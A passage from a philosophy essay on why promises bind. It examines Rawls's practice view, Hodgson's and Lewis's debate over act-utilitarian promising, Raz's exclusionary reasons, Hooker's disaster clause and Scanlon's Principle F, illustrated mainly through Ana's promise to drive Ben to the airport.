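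Searle's best reply is that Jones was taking part in the practice of promising, not observing it as an anthropologist would. He used the words seriously, and Smith may have lent him the money because of them. Jones can hardly take the money as a participant and then decide, when the debt falls due, that he was only an observer. This is a good reason for him to pay, but it is good because people ought not to take the benefits of a practice and refuse its burdens, or perhaps because Jones ought not to exploit Smith's trust. Either way, the reply adds a moral premise, which Searle had hoped to avoid.

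The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point by distinguishing two kinds of conventionalism about promises. Ontological conventionalism holds that promises could not exist, or could not be understood, without a convention. Normative conventionalism holds that promises bind because of some prior obligation to the convention or its participants. A philosopher can hold either view without the other. Hobbes, for example, thought that a person could make a promise by an act of will, transferring a right to someone else, but that it would be void without a state strong enough to enforce promises. Rawls's comparison with baseball supports only the ontological view.

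Michael Thompson pressed a similar objection to Rawls in *Life and Action* (2008). Salvatore (2015), in *Thompson on Rawls and Practices*, explains that on Thompson's reading, Rawls needed a principle that automatically transfers the justification of a practice to the acts under it. If the practice of promising is good, then it is also good for Jones to pay Smith as he promised. Thompson thought Rawls was not entitled to this principle, because his idea of a practice also fits games. A chess player can cite the rules to explain why he had to move his bishop, but the rules don't give him a moral reason to move it. Likewise, when Jones explains that he is in a hurry to pay because he promised, he shows only what the practice requires of him.

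Salvatore replies that "Two Concepts of Rules" contains no such automatic principle. This fits Rawls's description of his point as logical, but Jones still needs a reason to pay. Rawls's later appeal to fairness gives Jones a moral reason, but not a utilitarian one.

### Could act utilitarians make promises at all?

Unlike the earlier critics, who challenged Rawls, D. H. Hodgson challenged act utilitarians in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that people who applied the act-utilitarian principle to every decision, even without ever making a mistake, would probably produce worse results than people who followed ordinary moral rules. In particular, the act utilitarians could not usefully promise one another anything.

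Hodgson thought promises would be useless in a society where everyone is a perfectly rational act utilitarian and knows that everyone else is too. Suppose Ana and Ben live in such a society, and Ana promises to drive Ben to the airport on Friday. She will come only if coming does the most good. It will do some good if Ben is waiting for her, but none if he has already left in a taxi. He will wait only if he expects her to come. But Ben knows how Ana thinks, so he can expect her to come only if he believes she expects him to wait, and she can expect that only if she believes he expects her to come. The promise doesn't help, because nobody in their society does anything simply because they promised. Hodgson thought the same circularity would prevent people from telling each other anything useful.

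MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”*, a teaching handout on Peter Singer's reply to Hodgson, points out that even a successful argument of this kind would not obviously show that act utilitarianism is false. It might show only that people would do better not to live by it. But Singer did not think the argument succeeded. He observed that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose a traveller must choose among four buses, only one of which goes to his town, and there is a 1 in 2 chance that he will believe what a stranger tells him. If she names the right bus, he has a 1 in 2 chance of getting home. If she names a wrong one, he must disbelieve her and then pick the right bus from the other three, so his chance is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 6. She therefore has a reason to tell the truth, and he has a reason to expect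 her to.

The handout's objection is that this reason disappears if there are only two possible answers, as when a traveller asks a stranger whether a late train runs on Mondays. If the traveller disbelieves a false answer, he ends up believing the true one, so his chance of being right is 1 in 2 whatever the stranger says.

### Lewis's two buttons

David Lewis, an American philosopher who had recently written a book on conventions, chose an example with only two answers. In *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), two act utilitarians must coordinate which buttons they press, and one sends the other a message saying which she has pressed. Suppose that each can press red or green, that matching buttons produce 10 units of good, and that any other combination produces none. The message says "red". The results are:

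| | He presses red | He presses green |
|---|---|---|
| She pressed red, so the message is true | 10 | 0 |
| She pressed green, so the message is false | 0 | 10 |

If he thinks the message has probability *q* of being true, pressing red has an expected value of 10*q* and pressing green 10(1 − *q*), so he should press red if *q* is more than one half. Hodgson's challenge is to explain why *q* should be more than one half. They would do well if she told the truth and he believed her, but they would do just as well if she lied and he pressed the opposite button. Being rational and benevolent gives them no reason to favour one arrangement over the other.

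Lewis accepts that these facts alone do not settle the matter, but denies that the two people have only these facts to reason from. In his abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, he says Hodgson tacitly assumed that his utilitarians have no premises beyond those stated in the example. But they may also know, for instance, that people like them have generally told the truth when it was useful for the hearer to know it. If this makes *q* 0.9, pressing red is worth 9 units and pressing green is worth 1. Since she knows he will reason this way, she has an excellent utilitarian reason to tell the truth.

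Adrian Piper argues in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* that this reply assumes what Hodgson had questioned. Piper makes the objection against both Lewis and Allan Gibbard, who had answered Hodgson in his 1971 dissertation with a case about two people arranging to play tennis. Both replies rely on precedents. Piper argues that no precedent could get started in a society whose only public principle is to do the most good, because people would need some earlier regularity that the principle itself could not justify.

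This objection is stronger against a society that has always been act utilitarian than against people who became act utilitarians after growing up with ordinary truth-telling. A regularity can be evidence even if no principle justified it. If nearly all the messages he received last year were true, he has reason to believe this one unless her utilitarianism gives him reason to doubt it, and here it doesn't. Even in Piper's society, a few true messages sent by chance might start a habit that everyone then had reason to continue, just as Hume's rowers fell into a rhythm without first justifying it.

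Lewis's reply therefore shows that act utilitarians could communicate and coordinate, but not that they could promise as other people do. In his example, the message reports something already done, both people want the same result, and nothing else is at stake. Suppose instead that she promises on Monday to press red on Friday. On Friday she finds that pressing green would ruin the match but do 11 units of good elsewhere. As an act utilitarian she presses green, and he gets nothing for having relied on her.

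Singer had suggested that an act utilitarian who makes a promise could be saying that she strongly expects to keep it, because she now intends to and because the promisee will be counting on her. According to the MIT handout, this is probably less useful than an ordinary promise, since it is really a prediction. That seems right, though such a promise would still have some value. If Ana tells Ben that she will come, he will wait for her, and his waiting gives her a further reason to come. But Ben would still have to consider what else might come up on Friday.

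Rawls said that people who try to coordinate by predicting one another's decisions are bound to fail. Lewis's example shows that this is too strong, but predictions can also lead people to a worse result than they could have reached. Regan distinguishes between whether the best results for a group are *compatible* with everyone's following act utilitarianism and whether following it *ensures* those results. Suppose two people each press a red or a green button. If both press red, they produce 10 units; if both press green, they produce 6; and if they press different colors, they produce nothing. If each expects the other to press green, each does best by pressing green, so they get 6 although neither has made a mistake. Under Regan's own theory, each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do her part in the best plan for the group.

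Smart had described a similar failure. Four act utilitarians are driving towards a crossroads in a country without traffic rules. The best result would be for one to go on while the others stop, which gains *m* units because somebody catches a train. A crash costs *n* units for each driver in it. Nobody can be sure what the others will do, so they all stop and gain nothing. Suppose that stopping then becomes a habit, which each driver keeps to with probability *p*. Smart calculates that it is rational for one of them to go on only if

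*m* > 3*n*(1 − *p*).

If a crash is a thousand times as bad for each driver as catching the train is good, *p* must be above about 0.9997. A rule about who goes first would help them a good deal. Smart could welcome such a rule as a way to predict what the other drivers will do, but it would work best among drivers who did not ask whether their case was an exception.

### What Rawls can keep

Rawls's argument about usefulness mostly withstands these objections. People can have good utilitarian reasons to maintain a public practice in which "it was best on the whole" does not count as an excuse. Lyons's derivation does not apply to rules that people must learn and trust one another to follow, and neither Singer nor Lewis shows that act utilitarians could offer one another anything as dependable as an ordinary promise. How strict the practice should be remains a factual question.

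Rawls can also keep the distinction between asking whether a practice is good and asking what its rules require. But he can't use it to show that someone who offers the forbidden excuse has misunderstood promising, or that she has a reason to follow the rules.

A utilitarian might try to close this gap by cultivating a firm habit of keeping promises. The MIT handout compares such a habit to parents' love for their children. The world is better for that love, even though parents sometimes help their own children when they could have done more good for a stranger. A utilitarian could want Ana to care about her promises in the same way, and could raise his own children to do so. Hodgson pointed out that people who form such habits have partly given up applying the act-utilitarian principle. And if Ana goes to the airport out of habit on a morning when the food bank needed her more, an act utilitarian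 still has to say that she acted wrongly, however glad he is that she has the habit.

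## Excluded reasons and exceptions for disaster, 1971 to 2000

If Ana would do more good at the food bank than by driving Ben to the airport, a reason for her to drive him has to come from something other than the results. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls looked for this reason in fairness to other people who make and keep promises.

### Fairness to other promisors

Rawls now separates the rule of promising from the principle of fidelity, the moral principle that people should keep their promises. According to the rule, anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions obtain. Rawls compares this to a rule of a game and says that no moral requirement follows from such a convention alone. He thereby concedes Hare's point against Searle. The principle of fidelity therefore needs a separate argument.

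Rawls derives the duty to keep promises from a more general principle of fairness. A person ought to do her part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used its opportunities to advance her interests. When people restrict their own liberty for mutual advantage, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit.

Ben could rely on Ana's word on Monday because people generally keep their promises even when something better turns up. Ana made use of this to get him to stop looking for another lift. If she goes to the food bank on Friday, she has used other people's restraint without showing any herself. She leaves to others the burden of passing up better uses of their time after giving their word. That burden was hard to see when Ewing's argument about taxes was applied to her. Most free riders keep what they gain,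 whereas Ana gives it to hungry people. That makes her more likeable, but she still claims a freedom that other promisors deny themselves.

Fairness also applies to the son who made a secret promise to his dying father. He benefited from his father's trust, so he is obliged to keep the promise whether or not anyone would find out.

Rawls now argues from what people would choose in the "original position", an imaginary situation in which they settle the principles of their society without knowing their own places in it, rather than from utilitarianism. He argues that once they had chosen principles of justice for institutions, they could not also adopt utility as the general standard for individuals. If they did, a legislator would have to support both the most just statute and the one that would produce the most satisfaction, and these might be different. People in the original position would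 instead choose the principle of fairness, partly because it lets them start joint ventures by giving one another their word.

Rawls thinks this solves a puzzle raised by the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard. Promises seem to depend on an earlier promise to keep promises, but nobody made one. Rawls replaces that earlier promise with a just practice and a principle that people *would* accept, so no actual earlier agreement is needed.

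Rawls also changes his explanation of the excuses. In 1955 he relied partly on the meaning of the word "promise", but he now declines to treat promising as just by definition. A practice that held people to words spoken in their sleep or under threat would be unjust, and fairness does not require anyone to support an unjust practice. He adds that the promisor needs a reasonably fair bargaining position. This condition might excuse a labourer who promised to work for almost nothing because he had no other way to eat.

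Rawls says less about how strictly promises bind. He holds that other moral principles may override or cancel an obligation, and he denies that duties such as fidelity always take priority over duties such as beneficence. He suggests that an obligation may weigh differently in a conflict because the person took it on freely, but admits that he can state priority rules for only a few cases. Fairness therefore gives Ana a reason to go to the airport, but Rawls has not shown that this reason outweighs the good she could do at the food bank.

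### Reasons that a promise excludes

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought that a promisor should not simply weigh all the reasons for and against performing. In "Promises and Obligations" (1977) he argued that a promise gives the promisor a reason to perform and also a reason not to act on certain other reasons, whatever their weight. He called the second an exclusionary reason. Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023) quotes his later claim that such reasons are crucial to understanding promises, orders, decisions and authority.

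In Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), a father promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education solely in the son's interests. The fees at one school would prevent the father from giving up his job to write a book. This gives him a real reason to choose another school, but he has promised not to act on it.

Suppose Ana has promised to drive Ben to the airport, which has a weight of 5, but could work at the food bank instead, which has a weight of 6. If she only compares the weights, she goes to the food bank. Ross would multiply the value of the promised act, say by 2, so driving Ben outweighs the food bank by 10 to 6, but it would not if the food bank's weight rose to 11. On Raz's account, a promise excludes acting on certain reasons, though most promises do not list them. If Ana's promise excludes ordinary better uses of her morning, the food bank's weight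 makes no difference, whether it is 6 or 11. She should drive Ben because no reason she may act on counts against it.

Suppose, though, that a promise of a lift does not exclude helping someone who is badly hurt, and that the injured cyclist's need has a weight of 20. Ana then weighs 20 against 5 and stops to help him. A reason that is not excluded can still be outweighed. If she passes a neighbour who has locked himself out on a mild morning, and helping him has a weight of 3, she may take that into account but should drive on.

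It is hard to say which reasons a promise excludes. Ben asked for a promise so that Ana would not reconsider whenever something better came up, and he can hardly have wanted her to leave an injured cyclist bleeding in the road. But a critic may suspect that people say the promise doesn't exclude the cyclist's need because they have already decided he matters more. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, also thinks that obligations exclude some considerations from deliberation, and he argues that if obligations can conflict, the excluded considerations may well include other obligations. So we can't simply say that a promise excludes mere benefits and never duties. Raz's account explains how a promise could defeat a weightier reason, but people still have to use the promise's purpose to work out which reasons it excludes.

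Raz also differs from Rawls about where the obligation comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that promising is a "normative power", an ability to change people's duties by an act meant to change them, and that people have this power because it is valuable to them. Raz compares a promise to a decision. Someone who decides to write a symphony closes off other projects, and could not finish it if she reopened the question every morning. A promise also closes off options, but it is a commitment to another person, who can then depend on it.

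### Is it irrational to ignore a good reason?

Ana may agree that the food bank still gives her a valid reason, and even the weightier one, since her promise has not made anybody less hungry. It then seems irrational for her to act as if that reason did not exist. An opponent can also say that exclusionary reasons are unnecessary, because if Ana ought to drive Ben, the promise must have outweighed the food bank. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, recalls three formal debates with Raz about exclusionary reasons in the 1980s.

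Raz replied that an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain considerations, and that people may still think about them. Ana may think about the food bank all the way to the airport and regret not being there. He also argued that people sometimes come closer to doing what their reasons support if they do not try to act on those reasons directly. In one of his examples, a friend offers a woman a complicated investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is exhausted and upset, and turns it down because she does not trust herself to judge it, which most people would think sensible. Her tiredness is a reason for her not to act on her own assessment of the investment, though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

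This example shows that setting valid reasons aside can be rational, but it doesn't settle Ana's case, because the woman doubts her own judgment and Ana may not. If human error were the only ground for excluding a reason, Smart could reply, as he did about the almanac, that someone who has checked her calculation should use it.

Raz has a better answer for promises. Ana gave Ben control over one of her decisions, and he doesn't have that control if she may still act on whichever reason is weightiest on Friday. Anyone who insists that she must always act on the weightiest reason is denying that people can give such control away, which is the point in dispute. So the charge of irrationality fails as a general objection. But Ana could still ask what will be lost if she takes the decision back just this once, since the value of being able to make promises is not obviously the value of keeping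 this one. Raz himself became dissatisfied with his explanation of the reason to keep a promise. In *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?* (2012), he developed one explanation from his earlier account, raised difficulties for it, and replaced it with another.

### Hooker's firm rule

In *Ideal Code, Real World*, Brad Hooker returned to judging by results and defended a form of rule consequentialism. He compares codes by the expected value of having the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalize them, with some priority given to the well-being of the worst off. Someone who has internalized a rule is reluctant to break it and feels guilty if she does.

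In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), Hooker gives the familiar reasons for not teaching people simply to maximize expected value: ignorance, the effort of calculating, and bias. He adds that people who knew of one another's bias would work hard to protect themselves and would seldom risk cooperating.

Keeping a promise is very often a nuisance to the promisor, so, as Liberman reports, Hooker thinks that promisees need assurance that promisors have little room to talk themselves out of it. A rule that required people to keep promises only when doing so was beneficial would leave too much room. So would a rule with a hundred exceptions, which would also take longer to teach. The extra teaching helps Hooker resist Lyons's argument, because each further exception has to do enough good to justify the effort of teaching it.

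Act consequentialists can accept nearly all of this as advice on raising children, but they must still call some of the resulting acts wrong. In Hooker's example, an employee truthfully tells her boss that she left work early, although a lie would have had slightly better results. Hooker can say that her answer was right, and he can say the same of Ana if she drives to the airport.

Smart would ask why anyone should follow the rule when breaking it does more good. Hooker need not begin with a commitment to doing as much good as possible. Woodard (2022) notes in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* that Hooker uses reflective equilibrium, which tests a theory partly by how well it fits the moral convictions people hold after careful thought. One such conviction is that a promise can require something other than what would do the most good, and Hooker believes that any plausible theory must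 accommodate it. He therefore does not fail by his own standard when following the rule does less good than breaking it. But this defence will not persuade Smart, who thinks that such convictions should give way when they conflict with utility.

Liberman also worries that Hooker's argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that promises sometimes give way, for instance to a more important duty. If promisors are so eager to escape that nobody can trust them to judge whether a promise is beneficial, they can presumably also persuade themselves that they have a more important duty. Hooker has to claim that people abuse some exceptions more easily than others. This is plausible, since it is easier to convince oneself that a lift does not matter much than that there is a cyclist in the road. But he then has to be careful about which exceptions he adds.

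### How bad must a disaster be?

Hooker's most important exception is a disaster clause, an overriding rule that permits people to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. Hume's open granaries and the defence Rawls allowed when keeping a promise would have severe consequences served a similar purpose. Hooker justifies the clause in the same way as the rest of the code, by arguing that people who internalized it would do better than people who kept their promises even while a town flooded.

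For him, what counts as a disaster depends on what someone would do to prevent it. Preventing a small disaster may justify breaking a small promise, but it takes a larger disaster to justify stealing and a much larger one to justify seriously injuring innocent people. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, explains why a single standard would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, and if it always did, people would be allowed to cut off one person's legs to save another person's life.

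A sliding scale avoids both results, but it uses the word "disaster" loosely. Woodard describes a series of cases in which someone has promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent a harm only by breaking the promise. The harm is trivial in the first case and enormous in the last. He thinks she has the same kind of reason to prevent the harm in every case, and that this reason eventually becomes strong enough to outweigh the promise. If so, the clause only marks the point at which a harm is serious enough to justify breaking the promise, and Hooker's verdicts will look much like Ross's. But Hooker can explain, as Ross does not, why a code with such a point is better than one without it.

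Leonard Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, pressed a version of the worry that the threshold for disaster will keep falling until any net gain counts as preventing one. In Woollard's retelling, a demon will torture 8,000,000 Londoners for a year unless John tells Harriet a lie. John should obviously lie. He should also lie to save 7,999,999, and so on down, until the number is too small to count as a disaster. Kahn quotes Richard Arneson, who asks why, if it is irrational to follow the code when this leads to disaster, it isn't irrational when it leads to a near disaster.

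Kahn answers that the boundary is precise. A situation counts as a disaster if allowing everyone to break the rule in it would have better results than not allowing them to. If this test were applied separately to every kind of situation, all of Lyons's exceptions would come back as disasters. Woollard objects that Kahn has left out how hard the rule would be to internalize. People would find it very hard to learn exact numbers for every rule and circumstance, or to see a great moral difference between torturing *n* people and torturing *n* − 1. She compares this to teaching them that pain matters less on Tuesdays. She thinks the best code would leave some cases indeterminate, and that this counts in its favour.

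Her reply also suggests an answer to Arneson. Each time the clause's threshold drops, more situations seem to qualify, promisors make more mistakes, and promisees can rely on them less. A near disaster may be almost as bad as a disaster, but a rule that also excuses people for near disasters could be much worse than one that excuses them only for disasters. This explains why the threshold needs to be high, but not exactly how high.

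The clause is harder to apply to disasters that never end. Suppose a man has promised to repay Ben £1,000 on Friday, but could use the money to save several children from going blind. Compared with a late repayment, their blindness is surely a disaster, and there will be more such children next Friday. Hooker requires agents to help people in need only until their sacrifices, added up over time, become significant. This limit protects the man's own money, but it doesn't settle whether he may give away what he owes Ben. Hooker's better answer is that few people would lend if debtors could do this whenever they liked. The code should therefore require the man to give from his own money. But then whether the clause applies depends on whether the emergency is exceptional, as well as on the size of the disaster.

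### How likely, and who decides?

A promisor is never certain that keeping her word will lead to disaster. If the clause covered every possible disaster, it would cover almost anything. As with Rawls's defence of severe consequences, counting expected harm does not help, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people would count as 8,000 deaths. The AI researcher's estimate is of this sort. Hooker uses expected value to choose between codes, but this does not commit him to a code that requires people to use it when deciding whether to keep their promises. The code with the highest expected value may well require them to ignore very small chances.

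Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. Suppose people make 10,000 promises, and keeping exactly one of them would lead to a disaster that costs 5,000 units. Promisors always notice when this is so, but they also wrongly foresee a disaster in 1 per cent of the other cases, and each mistaken breach costs 20 units. They will then use the clause about 101 times and be right once. It still gains

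5,000 − (100 × 20) = 3,000 units.

So even a clause that people nearly always misuse can be worth having if disasters are bad enough. But promisees will notice how easily promisors are frightened. If each of the 10,000 gives up half a unit to take precautions, the total loss is 5,000 units, which turns the gain of 3,000 into a net loss of 2,000.

Now suppose that the clause covers only dangers that anyone on the spot could recognise. It may have only a 90 per cent chance of catching the real disaster, but if there is just one mistaken breach and nobody bothers with precautions, its expected gain is

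(0.9 × 5,000) − 20 = 4,480 units.

The broader clause would do better with other figures, particularly if only an expert could foresee the worst disasters. But Hooker's own argument about bias gives him reason to prefer the narrower one. He cannot appoint an umpire, and somebody who finds a child drowning has no time to consult anyone. A promisor who has a week to decide, and whose evidence other people could examine, has less excuse for relying on her own opinion. Hooker also thinks that moral rules should be suitable for everyone to know about, so he can't defend the broader clause by assuming that promisees won't know about it.

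### Thresholds outside consequentialism

Many philosophers who reject consequentialism want an exception for disasters. On their view, called threshold deontology, some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, unless the harm of not doing them reaches a certain level. Moore, who argued with Raz about exclusionary reasons, is one of its best-known defenders.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000), argued that any such level is arbitrary. If people may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives but not to save 999, there has to be a reason why one more life makes so much difference. He also noted a strange effect of thresholds. If 999 people are in danger, someone could apparently make it permissible to commit the torture that would save them all by putting one more person in danger.

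Kahn argues that every plausible ethical theory needs something like a disaster clause, so if the vagueness of "disaster" is a problem, it is a problem for everyone. That seems right, except for people who would keep a promise whatever happened. But Woodard thinks that consequentialists like Hooker can explain why preventing harm sometimes takes priority, while other believers in thresholds cannot. A threshold deontologist who starts from the victim's rights still has to explain why those rights give way when many people would otherwise be harmed.

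She does not have to give an exact number. Nobody can say how many minutes after sunset it becomes night, but midnight is still night. Alexander's objection rules out a sharp line set by morality itself, but people can still draw one. A legislature does this when it lets citizens vote at eighteen, because everyone needs to know who may vote and any age near eighteen would do. Ana and Ben can also draw a line. If Ana promises on Monday to drive Ben unless her mother goes into hospital, they both know before Friday what will excuse her.

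## Scanlon's principle of fidelity and the debate since 1990

If Ana goes to the food bank instead of driving Ben to the airport, she owes an apology to Ben, not to everyone else who makes and keeps promises. T. M. Scanlon thought this was a problem for Hume and Rawls. In "Promises and Practices" (1990), and more fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that a promise binds because of what the promisor has deliberately led the promisee to count on. He thought it could bind in the same way even where no practice of promising existed.

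### Who has been wronged?

By 1971 Rawls held that a promise-breaker is unfair to the other people who keep the practice going. Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that all these people should then have the same complaint against Ana and the same power to forgive her. But in practice, strangers may criticise Ana, while only Ben can forgive her, and he is the one she has to make it up to.

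*Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, a paper that defends practice views, illustrates the difficulty with two promises. A man could promise either a woman or her sister that he will take the woman to the store tomorrow. If he then stays at home, he wrongs whichever of them he made the promise to, although in both cases he fails to do the same thing and takes the same unfair advantage of the practice.

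The paper answers that people who take part in a practice contribute to it as well as benefit from it. Because they have kept their own promises, they have a claim to the benefits the rules assign them, and the rules of promising assign this benefit to the promisee. This explains why Ben gets the apology, much as the rules of a queue give the next place to a particular person. But if Ben has a claim because he has done his share, someone who has never kept a promise would seem to have none, yet Ana would wrong that person too if she promised him a lift and didn't give it.

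### Two strangers at a river

Scanlon's best-known example involves no social practice of promising. Two hunters from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river. One has lost his boomerang and the other his spear, and each weapon has landed on the other hunter's bank. The boomerang thrower leads the spearman to believe that he will return the spear if he gets the boomerang back first. The spearman returns the boomerang, and the boomerang thrower walks off without returning the spear.

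Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, describes the hunters as successfully promising to exchange weapons. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, says that nobody in the example makes a promise and that one man misleads the other. If Liberman is right, promises can exist without a practice. On the course notes' reading, the case shows only that people can wrong each other by disappointing expectations where there is no practice, which Hume could accept. That is enough for Scanlon, who argues that breaking a promise is one instance of this wider wrong.

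The spearman may have been foolish to go first, as Hume might say of him and of the farmer who helps with the first harvest, but that doesn't excuse the man who took advantage of him.

But suppose the boomerang thrower meant to return the spear and changed his mind once he had what he wanted. He has not lied, so a rule against deception does not cover him. Most people who make a promise and later find something better to do are in his position, and Scanlon needs a further principle to explain why they must still keep their word.

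### Principle F

Scanlon sets out several principles about the expectations people create in one another. People must not manipulate others by misleading them about what they will do, and they must take care not to create false expectations that others would lose by relying on. If someone is about to lose by relying on an expectation, the person who created it must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. She can often satisfy these principles by giving a timely warning or paying compensation. Only the principle of fidelity, Principle F, requires her to do what she has led the other person to expect.

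A case that Scanlon calls the Guilty Secret shows why he thinks warnings and compensation are not enough. Suppose Ana knows an embarrassing story about Ben, and he asks her to promise not to tell it. He would have done nothing differently if she had refused, so he loses nothing by relying on her, and there is nothing to compensate. A warning that she is about to tell the story would be no use to him either. But if she tells it, he has good reason to complain. Principle F applies to Ana if six conditions hold:

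1. Ana voluntarily and intentionally leads Ben to expect that she will keep the secret unless he consents to her telling it.
2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She acts in order to assure him, and has good reason to think that she has succeeded.
4. Ben knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Ana intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Ben knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

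Ana must then keep the secret unless Ben consents to her telling it or she has a special justification. The last three conditions ensure that everything is in the open between them, so Ana can't say afterwards that she didn't know he was counting on her. A version Scanlon published in 2001, which Thomsen (2011) quotes in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, also requires that nobody has put Ana under objectionable constraint and that she adequately understands her situation. It therefore does not oblige Hume's frightened traveller to pay the robber.

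None of the conditions includes saying the words "I promise". Scanlon thinks those words are one efficient way to give assurance, and that a practice may make them more efficient, but that people can give the same assurance in other ways.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon defends Principle F with contractualism, his general theory of right and wrong. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it places on her with the burdens that others would bear without it.

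Principle F places only a small burden on promisors, because they can avoid it. Ana can decline to promise, or say that she means to keep the secret but may change her mind. Promisees would lose more without the principle. In Thomsen's example, a mother asks her elder son to promise that he will look after his brother on a week's trip abroad. She wants some peace of mind, but mainly she wants the younger boy looked after, and a comforting lie would not ensure that. Scanlon's term "the value of assurance" covers both interests, and he regards the interest in what actually happens as more important.

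A weaker principle would require Ana to keep the secret only if doing so seems best to her when the moment comes. If she is a decent person, Ben could have expected that much without asking for a promise. He was worried about exactly those occasions when she would think it best to tell the story, for instance because it might cheer up a dull dinner for a dozen people and embarrass only one man. So Ben has a strong reason to reject the weaker principle, while Ana has only a slight reason to reject the stricter one.

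Rawls and Hooker also warned that promisees could not rely on promises that promisors were free to reconsider. But they were mainly concerned with what people in general would lose, whereas Scanlon asks what Ana could say to Ben. This gives Scanlon a reply to Smart's charge of rule worship: Ana has to justify herself to Ben, and he need not accept the other guests' enjoyment of the story as a justification. Smart would deny that she owes Ben a justification if breaking the promise produced more happiness overall, so the reply will persuade only people who already find something like Scanlon's theory plausible.

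The burden on promisors may also be greater than Scanlon allows. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, borrows an example from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man sells his house, keeps the empty lot next door, and mentions that he intends to build a home on it. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station there. If the buyer of the house wanted assurance about the lot, and all of this was mutual knowledge, Principle F seems to bind the seller even though he never meant to commit himself. Scanlon thinks the seller could easily have said that he might change his mind. Owens finds it rather unfair to hold him to so much because he forgot to say so.

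### Special justification

Scanlon's test can also help decide what counts as a special justification. In a 1990 passage that van Roojen quotes, Scanlon wrote of "some truly compelling reason for failing to appear". Thomsen says the reason must be one that the promisee can reasonably accept. So for each proposed exception, we can ask whether someone in Ben's position could reasonably reject it.

Ben could hardly reject an exception for injured cyclists. He would rarely lose his lift because of it, and he might need the same help himself one day. An exception for illness also seems acceptable, at least if Ana is too ill to drive safely. But an exception for any better use of the morning would take away most of what he wanted from the promise. An exception for large gains that are obvious to everybody is harder to judge. Ben would lose a little assurance, but the people who would benefit could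 object to a principle that ignored them. Scanlon's theory provides a way to argue about such exceptions, but it doesn't set an exact threshold.

A promisor may not need an exception if the promise has lost its point. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, describe a violinist, Grace, who has promised her neighbour Harper not to play on Sundays. Grace's obligation weakens as Harper gradually goes deaf. In another case, Leo promises a model ship to Karen, who shares his passion for collecting them. Karen then loses interest, sells her collection, and wants the ship for kindling. Riedener and Schwind think Leo need not give it to her, even though she has not released him from the promise.

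Riedener and Schwind explain these cases by arguing that a promisor communicates, openly or by implication, a reason to do the promised act for the promisee's sake. The promise strengthens this reason and, as on Raz's view, excludes acting on some of the reasons against the act. If the communicated reason disappears, so does the obligation. For example, if Ben's flight is cancelled, Ana no longer has to drive him to the airport.

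This leaves limited room for case-by-case reasoning. Ana may now ask what her promise was for, but the only reason that matters is the one she communicated to Ben, and it must concern him. The food bank's needs were not part of it. She also may not freely substitute something else she thinks would do Ben as much good. In one of their examples, Alice has promised to meet Brandon for a drink because he has had a bad week. She can't send him a set of Led Zeppelin records instead, even if they would improve his week just as much, because he could reasonably prefer her company.

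### May small chances of harm be added together?

Ana's morning at the food bank might make a small difference to many people. On Scanlon's theory, she can't add these differences together, because each person's objection to a principle counts only on its own. In his example, equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must do it however many people are watching.

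So Ana can't justify making Ben miss his flight by adding up forty slightly better lunches. A visitor who would otherwise go hungry all day has a serious complaint of her own. But food banks are short of help every week, so an exception for such complaints would leave promisees with very little to rely on.

If the catastrophe the AI researcher fears would kill everyone, his early launch improves each person's chance of surviving by one in a million, which is about the risk of dying on a drive of a couple of hundred miles. Some contractualists measure complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, an approach Johann Frick defended in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). By that measure, nobody has a very strong objection to a principle that requires the researcher to wait.

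This may seem too convenient, because a theory that considers only individual chances cannot distinguish the early launch from a very different case. Suppose 8 billion people each took a pill with a separate one-in-a-million chance of saving its taker's life. The pills would almost certainly save thousands of people, and it would be callous to dismiss those people because nobody knew who they were. The early launch gives each person the same chance, but it has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone at all.

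Scanlon held in 1998 that a low probability of harm does not reduce the complaint of the person who may suffer it, but does affect how much care other people must take. Even on that view, the people at risk may not want the researcher to launch, because they also benefit from safety tests that developers cannot cut short. A principle that let developers break their word because of private estimates of tiny probabilities would expose everyone to the developers' mistakes. Unless such estimates were very reliable, the people the researcher hopes to protect would have good reason to reject the principle he needs.

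### Does the principle go round in a circle?

Principle F applies only if Ana leads Ben to expect that she will perform. Scanlon says her promise does this partly by showing Ben that she knows it would be wrong not to perform. This reasoning is circular, because her obligation depends on Ben's expectation, which itself depends on her obligation. Pomona College's notes illustrate the same circle with a promise to mow a lawn.

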